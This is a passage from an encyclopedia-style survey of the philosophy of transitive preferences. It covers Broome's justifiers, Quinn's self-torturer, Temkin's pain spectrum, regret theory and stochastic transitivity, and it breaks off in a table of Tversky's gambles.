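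Broome proposed a general principle about comparatives that turned out to be false. According to his "collapsing principle", if X is definitely not redder than Y, but it is unclear whether Y is redder than X, then Y is definitely redder, and the same goes for every other comparative. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers to holiday in large countries, and beyond that their size makes no difference to him. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is a borderline case. For Elson's purposes, Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France may or may not be better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better, so it must be definitely large. But by the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France must be definitely not large. Broome accepts the counterexample, although he calls the property highly contrived. It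 shows that a plausible principle about all comparatives can fail in an unusual case, but it does not threaten transitivity.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about betterness, and people can prefer things that are not better. Extending it to preferences requires another premise, such as that preferring A to B means judging A to be better. Someone with cyclic preferences would then hold three judgements that cannot all be true. The cycle would be a mistake but still possible, and the argument would not apply to someone who prefers tea to coffee without thinking tea is the better drink. Filipović adds that even if the transitivity of goodness were a law of logic, it is unclear why it would apply to our choices as well as our beliefs.

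Dorr and colleagues extend their principles to verbs, including "like", but this alone does not rule out cyclic preferences, because preferring A to B is not the same as liking A more. Someone may prefer going to the dentist to staying at home without liking it more. If the two were the same, nobody could have a cycle of preferences, and we would have to describe Mr. S in some other way.

### Whether we could interpret a disordered agent

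Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, makes an argument that applies directly to preferences. He begins with how we work out what other people think and want. We have only their words and behaviour to go on, and many combinations of beliefs, desires and meanings could explain the same behaviour. We therefore start by assuming that the person is largely consistent and shares our basic beliefs and values, and we correct this as we learn more. Davidson also holds that a belief or desire has its content only as part of a larger network. For example, we could not say that someone thinks a piece of ice is melting if they had few true beliefs about ice, water or cold.

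Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and all their other choices are just as disordered. We could list what they picked from each pair, but we could not infer from the list what they wanted. Davidson drew a parallel with length. If one rod could be longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, without the first being longer than the third, we could not make sense of assigning lengths to rods. On this view, a person's choices are evidence of preferences only if the choices show some order.

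This rules out thorough disorder, but not an occasional cycle. Davidson calls consistency "a matter of degree" and says that we easily understand small lapses in someone who otherwise makes sense to us. We understand Mr. S's cycle because he has orderly preferences for higher rank and for more pay, and we can see how they combine to produce it. Ten options form 120 triples, and if only one is cyclic, an observer can still find plenty of order in the other 119. Davidson also argues that one mind can contain partly independent groups of beliefs and desires, each more consistent than the whole. He uses this idea to explain how people can act against their own best judgement.

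The argument also gives someone with a single cycle in their preferences no reason to remove it. If others can tell what the person prefers, the preferences are already orderly enough to interpret, so any reason to revise them must come from something other than interpretability.

In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) criticised Davidson for discussing the transitivity of preference only briefly, since Suppes thought psychologists had investigated few questions more thoroughly. The two had run experiments on decision making together more than two decades earlier. Suppes also remarked that neither Davidson's arguments nor his own replies proved anything in detail. Davidson does not say how much disorder would make interpretation impossible, so we cannot use his argument to tell whether any particular pattern of choices is too disordered to express preferences.

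Davidson does identify a difficulty in calling anyone irrational. If we explain a person's irrationality too well, it starts to look like a hidden form of rationality, but if we find the person incoherent too readily, we lose the background of rational thought that makes the diagnosis possible. Broome's example of Maurice, the traveller from the last section, raises the first problem.

### Maurice's choices

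Maurice has a reason for each of his three choices.

| Options | What he chooses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying home would be cowardly |

These choices form a cycle because cowardice matters only when the alternative to the mountains is staying home.

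One could therefore say that "staying home" covers two outcomes, staying home without being a coward and staying home after turning down the mountains. Maurice likes one and dislikes the other, which gives the following order:

Home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

This order accounts for all three of his choices and contains no cycle. It is also compatible with the logic of comparatives, which requires each word to keep the same meaning throughout. That logic applies once we have decided what the options are, but it does not determine whether staying home counts as one option or two.

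Under the finer description, transitivity requires Maurice to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever he could have gone to the mountains. James Dreier argued in 1996 that Maurice can still have such a preference, which he called non-practical. Maurice can imagine the choice without the cowardice and ask which he would prefer. If he would still prefer mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even under the finer description. Dreier concluded that transitivity still rules out some combinations of preferences.

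Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She still prefers mountaineering even to staying home as an alternative to Rome. She therefore fails the test that Dreier set for Maurice, though her preferences seem just as reasonable.

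Dreier could reply that Mauricette's case calls for dividing Rome into two outcomes and asking whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying home. Mamou anticipates this kind of amendment but thinks it is too demanding, because people would have to check every preference that might depend on the alternatives before they could claim to be rational.

### How any cycle could disappear

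Dividing any one of the three options removes the cycle. In the orders below, the brackets show the alternative on offer.

- Dividing home: home (Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering)
- Dividing Rome: Rome (mountaineering) ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome (home)
- Dividing mountaineering: mountaineering (home) ≻ home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering (Rome)

None of these orders depends on why Maurice or Mauricette has the preferences. Without limits, the same method would therefore remove any cycle, and transitivity would rule nothing out. Broome himself saw this danger.

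Filipović illustrates the problem with Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative, but likes it when Renault is. Herb can remove the cycle by claiming that "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes. Unlike Maurice, he seems to have no good reason for the distinction.

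The problem is most serious for what Broome calls the moderate Humean view, after the philosopher David Hume. On this view, no preference is irrational by itself, and reason requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. If the requirements of consistency are empty, reason requires nothing of preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome concluded that moderate Humeans must either accept every pattern of preferences as rational or give up their view.

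The money-pump argument faces the same problem, as *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges. An agent that refuses to pay for something it could have kept for free can claim that paying in that situation is a different outcome from paying in others. A money pump therefore works only if we have already decided which distinctions between outcomes to allow.

### Which differences count

Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and it has to affect how good the outcome is. If staying home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly, that cowardice is a justifier, and Maurice's preferences are transitive. Herb's cycle remains if his two Fiat outcomes differ in no way that matters, because they are then a single outcome.

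Broome also gives a version that allows any distinction between outcomes but requires people to be indifferent between those that do not differ in a justifier. This requires Herb to be indifferent between his two Fiat outcomes, but he ranks one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen, so he still violates a requirement of reason. Gustafsson adopts a similar principle for money pumps, under which two outcomes are the same exactly when reason requires indifference between them.

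Broome's principles keep transitivity from being empty, but applying them requires substantive value judgments. We must first decide whether cowardice and the name of the rejected car company are each worth caring about, and we cannot settle that by consistency alone. Moderate Humeans deny that a preference can be irrational on its own, so they cannot accept the principles. Broome would regard this as a reason to reject the Humean view rather than his principles.

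Filipović objects that it is hard to say which facts are justifiers. He imagines Maurice at home watching a documentary about mountains and feeling silly after turning down the real ones. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred is not. If it isn't one, Maurice has to ignore something that matters to him for no clear gain. Filipović also argues that the method is circular, because to decide whether the feeling makes one outcome better than the other, we already need to know whether it is rational to care about the feeling.

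Mamou tries to avoid these judgements by arguing that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent. Transitivity applies to the outcomes under that description, and a separate theory should determine which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović replies that Herb cares a great deal about which shares are the alternative. A complete description of what matters to him would therefore include that, and without rules for acceptable descriptions, his preferences count as transitive.

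A Humean can still criticise Herb in some versions of the example. If Herb cares only about returns, the alternative on offer makes no difference to him, so by his own standards he has only one Fiat outcome. In another version, he expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. A Humean can criticise that belief without judging his values. The disagreement with Broome is sharpest if Herb has no false beliefs and cares about the pairing for its own sake. Broome can say that this concern is unreasonable, while a moderate Humean must accept it.

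Filipović's own proposal is to stop dividing outcomes and give up the idea that transitivity is a universal requirement. Maurice's preferences would then be cyclic, but we could call them rational by denying that transitivity applies to choices like his, though it could still apply to Herb's investments. This keeps the requirement strong where it applies, but we would have to say which kinds of choice it covers, and that may require the same judgements about which reasons are good.

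## Cases in which cyclic preferences seem reasonable

Maurice's cycle disappears if we count staying home as two outcomes, and Herb seems to have no good reason for his. Critics of transitivity have looked for cycles that are harder to dismiss, in which every preference has an ordinary reason. The best-known examples involve changes too small to feel, trade-offs between a pain's intensity and duration, and regret.

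### The self-torturer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the puzzle of the self-torturer, which Warren Quinn published in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and the current increases so little from each setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference. Once a week he may try all the settings, but he must then return to his own and decide whether to move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

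For any two neighbouring settings, he prefers to stop at the higher one, because he feels no worse there and has another $10,000. But setting 1000 is agony, and once there he would return all $10,000,000 to turn the device off (White 2017). His preferences therefore form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

Quinn thought most of us are like this man in some way. One more bite of food gives us pleasure and doesn't make us look fatter, but many bites together do make us look fatter. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore adds the example of a smoker who always prefers to quit after the next cigarette, but would rather quit now than never.

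The self-torturer's case differs from a money pump, which would return him to his starting point with less money. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, points out that he cannot buy back a setting he has passed, so he never returns to where he started. He ends up at a new setting and would rather be back at the first one.

The difficulty already arises in the first week. The man could move to setting 1 and stop there, which he prefers to staying at 0, so it seems he should move. But the same reasoning applies at every later setting, so if he always does what he should, moving to 1 will eventually take him to 1000. He likes 1000 less than 0, so it seems he should not move. Portmore shows that these two lines of reasoning, combined with Quinn's assumptions, lead to a contradiction.

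#### Quinn's solution

Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. Suppose the man chooses setting 50, which earns him $500,000. When he gets there, he will still prefer 51. Quinn held that the man should stop anyway, because he foresaw this preference when he made the plan, and a reasonable plan that anticipated the later facts is still binding. Quinn rejected the advice to acquire better preferences, since the question was how the man should act on the preferences he has.

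This is close to McClennen's resolute choice, and Gustafsson's objection to that applies here too. At 50 the man prefers to move to 51, and his only reason not to is the plan. It is also hard to choose the stopping point, because he prefers each setting to the one before it, and these preferences give him no reason to stop before 1000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou has since proposed that people also appraise options as acceptable or unacceptable, and that rationality requires them to respect these appraisals as well as their preferences. The man could then rule out the agonising settings even though he cannot rank all 1,001. He would still have to choose among the acceptable ones, but a poor choice there would matter less.

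#### Whether every step can feel the same

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, replied that Quinn had described the case wrongly. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. During a trial period, the man tries the settings in different orders and describes each one as "not painful", "slightly painful" and so on. He then receives a record of how often he used each description at each setting. Since the first and last settings have very different records, some neighbouring settings must have different records too. For example, he might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next, and "slightly painful" the rest of the time. He should take this as evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more on average.

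Voorhoeve and Binmore give a proof of the same point in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*. They count two settings as feeling the same only if the man's reports at both have the same distribution. If every setting felt the same as the next in this sense, setting 1 would feel like setting 0, so would setting 2, and so on up to 1000. The man would then feel no discomfort at 1000, which contradicts the story.

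This doesn't require him to discriminate perfectly between settings. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts is crude, but if we raise the voltage in tiny steps, one of them will still change the reading from 0 to 1. The man may also be unable to distinguish two settings when he switches back and forth between them, even though they feel different when he reaches them from a distant setting. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that we find Quinn's description plausible partly because we imagine comparing only two neighbouring settings at a time.

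The proof shows that some steps make a difference, but not that any step hurts the man enough to outweigh the $10,000. Erik Carlson's 1996 revision of the puzzle allows for this. Each step may hurt slightly more, but never enough to outweigh the payment, yet the total pain outweighs the total payment. This is impossible if each increase in pain and each payment has a fixed value and we can add these values up, because a thousand steps that are each worth taking must then be worth taking together. Anyone who thinks the revised preferences are reasonable must therefore deny that the value of the whole series is the sum of the values of its steps.

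Voorhoeve and Binmore explain the revised preferences by the way people simplify comparisons. They use a procedure described by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, which resembles the rule of Tversky's employer:

1. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. If the options are similar in one respect only, ignore that respect and decide by the other.
3. Otherwise, use some other rule.

Neighbouring settings are similar in pain but not in money, so the man ignores the pain and takes the $10,000. Settings 0 and 1000 are not similar in pain or money, so he reaches the third step, where he decides based on the pain. He has ignored an increase in pain a thousand times, and he considers the total increase only in this last comparison.

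Voorhoeve and Binmore do not consider the procedure irrational in general. It saves effort, and few situations are designed to exploit it. But it serves the self-torturer badly, and it would give him a different ranking if someone presented the same settings differently. They conclude that he should revise his preferences.

#### Objections from smoking and vagueness

Tenenbaum and Raffman are not convinced by Arntzenius and McCarthy's reply. The man may care only about how he feels now, and he may feel no difference between two settings now even if he would describe them differently at other times.

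Their other objection uses a smoker who always wants the next cigarette but thinks that no amount of pleasure from smoking makes up for lung cancer. If each cigarette does a little more damage, there may be a point at which the next one is no longer worth it. But if each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of triggering cancer and gives the same pleasure, the smoker faces the same choice every time and could not work out when to stop from any record of past experience.

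Expected utility theory implies that the smoker should smoke all 100,000 cigarettes or none. If the pleasure of one cigarette outweighs its small chance of causing cancer, the pleasure of 100,000 outweighs their combined chance, which is at most 100,000 times as large. Someone who wants to smoke a moderate number and then stop must depart from the theory or value some cigarettes more than others.

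Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own solution on what they call vague projects, which are not completed at any definite moment. Living without serious pain is a plausible example, since no single step on the dial ruins it but enough steps together do. They argue that we can solve the puzzle by applying an ordinary principle of instrumental reasoning to such projects, without judging the man's preferences irrational.

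In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects that this cannot justify revising the theory of rational choice if the puzzle is a form of the sorites paradox. In that paradox, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, which implies that a single grain is a heap. Removing enough grains clearly does destroy a heap, so everyone has to explain what is wrong with the reasoning, and nobody accepts its conclusion. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's case rests on the sorites, but Elson argues that their defence fails for the self-torturer and does not extend to most other vague projects.

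### Intense pain and long pain

Quinn's case is about one man's preferences. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin used a similar series to argue that "better than" itself is not transitive.

In a lecture on *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin asked roughly forty people whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain, or a slightly less intense pain for two, three or five times as long. They all chose the shorter pain. He then described two very long lives. One had fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, followed by a pill to erase the memory. The other had sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture. All but one person preferred the life with the extra monthly bite, however long the two lives were.

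Temkin estimates that more than 95% of the thousands of people he has asked gave the usual answer to each question. If the same people answered both questions, at least 90% of them gave both usual answers. These figures are Temkin's impressions as a lecturer, not survey results, but few philosophers doubt that both answers are natural.

The first answer can be applied many times in a row. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) describes 26 experiences, labelled A to Z. A is one year of excruciating agony, B is two years of slightly less intense pain, C is four years of pain slightly milder still, and so on. Z is about 34 million years of mild pain like that of a hangnail. A seems better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z, but Z seems better than A. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* (Carlson) quotes an earlier version by Rachels, in which the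 pain lasts a hundred times longer at each step and the final pain lasts 10^50 years.

Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now describes the series as a conflict between three claims that cannot all be true:

- "Better than" is transitive.
- In general, a more intense pain is better than a slightly less intense one that lasts much longer.
- In general, a pain intense and long enough to do serious harm to a life is worse than a mild pain that does little harm, almost however long the mild pain lasts.

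He thinks giving up any of them has very implausible consequences. Without transitivity, for example, we could not rely on a common way of choosing between many options. A buyer choosing between seven cars might compare two, drop the worse one, compare the other with a third, and so on, finding a winner after six comparisons. If "better than" can form cycles, a car the buyer dropped early might be better than the winner, and the result could depend on the order of the comparisons.

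#### Temkin's explanation

Temkin contrasts two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. On the Essentially Comparative View, it also depends on the alternative it is compared with, and different factors can matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, we add up the suffering, and the longer pain is worse. When we compare torture with mosquito bites, we do not think the bites add up to something as bad as torture. On the Essentially Comparative View, both judgements can be correct, because we need not compare torture with mosquito bites in the way that we compare two similar pains.

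Rachels (1998) relies on the related idea that a large enough difference in degree can amount to a difference in kind. On this view, agony and a hangnail are different kinds of pain, but neighbouring pains in the series differ only in degree.

Some philosophers dispute Temkin's claims about which view of goodness leads to cycles. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield considers a meal whose value depends partly on which other meals were possible, and denies that this dependence undermines transitivity. The options may just need a fuller description, like Maurice's evening at home. In *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, Persson argues that cycles could arise even on the Internal Aspects View, which Temkin thinks rules them out. He points out that two things can have the same value but get it from different features.

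#### Nebel's reply

Nebel argues that the reasoning behind these examples leads to a conclusion harder to accept than a cycle. He adds pleasures to the pains, so that the series runs from a bad life to a good one.

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 101 million years, mild | 1 year, agony |
| B | About 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | … | … |
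| Z | 3 years, ecstasy | About 34 million years, very mild |

At each step the pleasure lasts half as long and the pain twice as long, with only a slight change in intensity. By the reasoning of the original examples, each life is therefore much worse than the one before. But by the same reasoning, Z is better than A, and Z even seems good overall while A seems bad, because A's mild pleasures cannot make up for a year of agony, and Z's ecstasy is worth a great deal of mild discomfort.

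Nebel then appeals to the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. A is bad and B is worse than A, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad, and repeating this shows that Z is bad, but Z is good. To keep the original judgements, we would have to say that a good life can be worse than a bad one, or that nothing is good or bad at all. Nebel finds both unacceptable, so he rejects the judgements that produced the cycle.

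The argument never assumes that "better than" is transitive, although one could question whether it is independent of that assumption. If a bad life is one that is worse than a neutral life, the principle says that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than a neutral life, then A is worse than a neutral life. That is a case of transitivity, which the original examples were meant to put in doubt. Nebel supports the principle with evidence from language, such as the fact that someone taller than a tall person must be tall by the same standard. This helps, but Temkin could reply, as he does to Broome, that the important relation between outcomes need not behave like an ordinary comparative.

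#### The comparison with vague terms

A defender of transitivity still has to say which judgement is mistaken. Nebel tentatively suggests that the examples are instances of the sorites paradox. Somewhere in the series from agony to a hangnail there must be a first experience that is not worse than A, but no step seems to be the right place for it, just as no single grain seems to separate a heap from a non-heap. On this view, one of the comparisons between neighbours is false, and we cannot tell which because the boundary is vague.

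The comparison with heaps is imperfect. We think that removing a grain leaves a heap only because the change is so small. But people seem to have a positive reason for thinking B worse than A, since the pain lasts twice as long. The suggestion is more convincing if something also explains why these judgements might be wrong.

Voorhoeve argues in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of "better than"* that people treat neighbouring intensities of pain as similar and decide by duration alone, much as the self-torturer ignores small increases in pain and decides by money. Together with research on how people evaluate painful episodes, this could explain the cycle without assuming that the judgements behind it are correct. It gives us some reason to distrust the comparisons between neighbouring options. It does not refute Temkin, who can reply that we should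 ignore a tiny difference in intensity.

One might also distrust judgements about millions of years of pain, since nobody can imagine pain lasting that long. Temkin answers that similar series can involve many people who each suffer briefly.

### Regret theory

Regret can produce a cycle among just three options, whereas the first two kinds of case involve long series. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) reports that economists took more interest in nontransitive preferences after 1982, when David Bell published one version of regret theory and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published another. The theory describes people who, when choosing, take into account that they will later compare the result with what the rejected option would have paid.

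Suppose that exactly one of three states will occur, each with probability 1/3, and that three bets pay as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

To compare two bets, the person takes the difference between their payments in each state and gives it a weight. A difference of 1 has a weight of 1, but a difference of 2 has a weight of 3, because missing a gain twice as large hurts more than twice as much. The weight is positive if the first bet pays more and negative if the second does. Since the states are equally likely, the person adds up the weights and prefers the first bet if the total is positive.

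| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| B against C | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| C against A | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The person therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In general, each total is the weight of a difference of 2 minus twice the weight of a difference of 1. The person avoids a cycle only if a difference of 2 counts exactly twice as much as a difference of 1, in which case every total is zero and they are indifferent between all three bets. If it counts less than twice as much, the cycle runs in the opposite direction.

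All three bets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so someone who cares only about how much they might win, and how likely it is, has no reason to prefer one to another. Regret theorists argue that people also care about what they missed. Winning 1 feels worse when the other bet would have paid 3 than when it would have paid 2. If that is a good reason to distinguish the two results, Broome could count them as different outcomes, and the cycle would disappear.

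The person also seems vulnerable to the standard money pump, provided that the weights change smoothly with the size of the difference, so that a small enough fee does not reverse any preference. A regret theorist can answer that someone who has seen all three bets may feel differently about them than someone who has seen only two. That answer requires a theory of regret for more than two options, and Gustafsson would object that a bet the person can no longer have is a sunk cost. Experimenters have tried to find out in the laboratory whether people actually choose in such cycles.

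#### Fishburn and Anand

Peter Fishburn developed a theory that allows cyclic preferences but keeps much of the mathematics of expected utility. He assigned a number to each pair of options rather than a score to each option. The number is positive if the person prefers the first option and negative if they prefer the second, and reversing the pair changes only its sign. To compare two lotteries, one averages these numbers over the possible pairs of prizes.

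This offers an answer to the complaint that a person with cyclic preferences has nothing to choose. In the example above, the number is +1 for A against B, B against C, and C against A. Suppose the person is also offered a lottery that gives an equal chance of receiving each bet. Against A, the lottery scores 0 if it yields A, −1 if it yields B and +1 if it yields C, which averages to 0. The same holds against B and C, so the person is indifferent between the lottery and each bet, and can choose the lottery without preferring anything else on offer. Fishburn showed that for any finite set of options, there is at least one lottery over them that the person likes at least as much as every alternative.

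The problem returns once the lottery has been drawn, because the person would prefer one of the other bets to whichever one they receive. Gustafsson's pump with the lottery ticket in *Money-Pump Arguments* exploits this preference.

Fishburn compared insisting on transitivity to rejecting non-Euclidean geometry in physics, which would have kept physics simpler but ruled out better theories. The comparison is a good reason to study nontransitive theories, but it does not show that people with nontransitive preferences are rational. He also suggested that nontransitive preferences might be transitive within a richer class of preferences over lotteries. Fosgerau and Rehbeck prove a result of this kind. If people choose each option with a probability proportional to the strength of their preference for it, and tend to choose an option more often when it improves, then someone who transitively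 ranks different ways of randomising could choose each option with the same probability as they do.

In *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993), the economist Paul Anand denied that the money-pump argument shows intransitive preferences to be irrational. He also argued that redescribing the options can make any intransitive behaviour transitive, as in Herb's case, and any transitive behaviour intransitive. A critic of intransitive preferences must therefore first defend one description of the options, as Broome tries to do with his justifiers.

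### Which premises the cases attack

Quinn attacks the money-pump argument's premise that a rational agent always swaps what it has for something it prefers. He does not dispute the argument about comparatives, and Andreou notes that Quinn even describes "better than" as transitive at one point. If the self-torturer can rationally stop at setting 50 while preferring setting 51, he can avoid disaster without changing his preferences, so the disaster no longer shows that they are at fault.

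Rachels and Temkin dispute the argument about comparatives, particularly its assumption that how good an outcome is doesn't depend on what we compare it with. If they are right, a person who always prefers the better outcome can have cyclic preferences without making a mistake. That would also undermine the money-pump argument's premise that rational preferences never lead to a sure loss, since this person would lose money by judging every pair correctly.

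Regret theorists can accept that a person should act on present preferences and that each bet pays a fixed amount. They dispute the assumption that a preference between two options stays the same when a third has been available. The trader in a money pump relies on that assumption at every offer after the first, as does Gustafsson when he asks Mr. S to choose from all three contracts at once.

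## Testing transitivity in human choice

Regret theory and the rule of Tversky's employer both predict that people will sometimes choose in cycles, and experimenters have looked for such cycles since the 1950s. The main difficulty is that a cycle may come from mistakes or a change of mind, so many experimenters ask about each pair repeatedly and study choice probabilities. P(A,B) is how often a person picks A when offered A and B. If the person must pick one, P(A,B) + P(B,A) = 1.

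### Transitivity for choice probabilities

Transitivity is a condition on preferences, and there are several ways to carry it over to probabilities. The three best-known conditions all concern a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. They differ in how often the person must then pick A over C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) ≥ 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least as large as the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C).
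- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. They must then pick A over C at least 50% of the time to meet the weak condition, 70% to meet the moderate one and 80% to meet the strong one. Each condition has to hold for every set of three options, whichever of them we call A, B and C.

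*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. Participants picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These figures meet the weak and moderate conditions but not the strong one, which requires KitKat to be picked over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time.

### One score with random noise

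The strong condition follows if each option has a single score and choices vary only because of random noise. Suppose that each time a person compares two options, they misjudge each score by a random amount and pick the option that then seems better. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the choice probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

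P(A,B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

Here F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2, so two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C). The difference u(A) − u(C) is the sum of u(A) − u(B) and u(B) − u(C), so it is at least as large as either of them. P(A,C) is therefore at least as large as both P(A,B) and P(B,C).

A common version is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the power u(A) − u(B). Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If a person picks A over B two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1. If the odds of choosing B over C are also 2 to 1, the odds of choosing A over C are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

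The strong condition can fail for someone with a fixed ranking if some pairs are harder to compare than others. In another of Si's examples, the probabilities are 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. Someone who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C but finds A and C hard to compare could choose this way. The probabilities violate both the strong and moderate conditions, even though the person chooses the preferred option in each pair more than half the time. A violation of either condition is therefore poor evidence of cyclic preferences.

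### A mixture of orderings

Choices can also vary because a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student, Jim, who meets his advisor three times a week and each time lets her choose between two of three places on campus, A, B and C. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day, which is next to A on Mondays, B on Wednesdays and C on Fridays.

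| Day | Her ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A ≻ B ≻ C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B ≻ C ≻ A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C ≻ A ≻ B | A | C | C |

If each ranking applies a third of the time, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each. Her choices violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is complete and transitive every day. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle in 1785 in the majority decisions of three voters with these rankings.

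The advisor's cycles would also run mostly in one direction. Suppose Jim asks her about each of the three pairs on a separate, randomly chosen day. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, or about 30%, and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27, or about 4%. Repeated cycles in the same direction therefore do not prove that a person has cyclic preferences.

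#### The triangle inequality

In a mixture of orderings, P(A,B) is the total probability of all the orderings that rank A above B. Economists also call this a random utility model, because a utility function can represent each ordering. Mixtures cannot produce every set of probabilities. Any single ordering agrees with at most two of the comparisons A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, since all three together would be a cycle. The average number of agreements across the mixture is therefore also at most two:

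P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

Because P(C,A) = 1 − P(A,C), we can rewrite this as the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

Jim's advisor is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another student's advisor, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His choices look more consistent and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they exceed the limit, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of orderings could produce them. He would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time to stay within it.

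Neither the weak condition nor the triangle inequality implies the other, as the two advisors show. The moderate condition implies both. It implies the triangle inequality because, if P(A,C) is at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities, the left side of the inequality is at most the larger of them, which cannot exceed 1. With up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of orderings exactly when every three options satisfy the triangle inequality in every order. With six or more, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

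A violation of the triangle inequality doesn't prove that someone has a cycle either. The person who finds A and C hard to compare has a single transitive ranking but still violates the inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The inequality assumes that people never mistakenly choose against the ranking they have at the time.

Theorists also disagree about whether someone whose choices fit a mixture is rational. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) describes a politician who, each time an issue comes up, tosses a coin to decide whether to argue as a Republican or as a socialist. Each position may be orderly, but most people would call the politician inconsistent. Jim's advisor seems rational because her ranking changes for a good reason, but choice probabilities alone cannot distinguish her from the politician.

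### Experiments that looked for cycles

In an early experiment, published by Kenneth May in 1954, people chose between hypothetical marriage partners with different attributes. Condorcet's pattern can arise when one person makes such choices. Suppose three partners rank A, B, C for intelligence, B, C, A for looks and C, A, B for wealth. Someone who always picks the partner who is better on two of the three attributes will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

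Fosgerau and Rehbeck note that May found cycles. But each participant compared each pair only once, so we cannot tell from the answers which cycles were mistakes. Tversky counted May's experiment among several that had not detected a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

#### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's experiment became the best-known evidence for intransitive preferences. He wanted to test whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. He used five gambles, each offering a chance of a prize and otherwise nothing.

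| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
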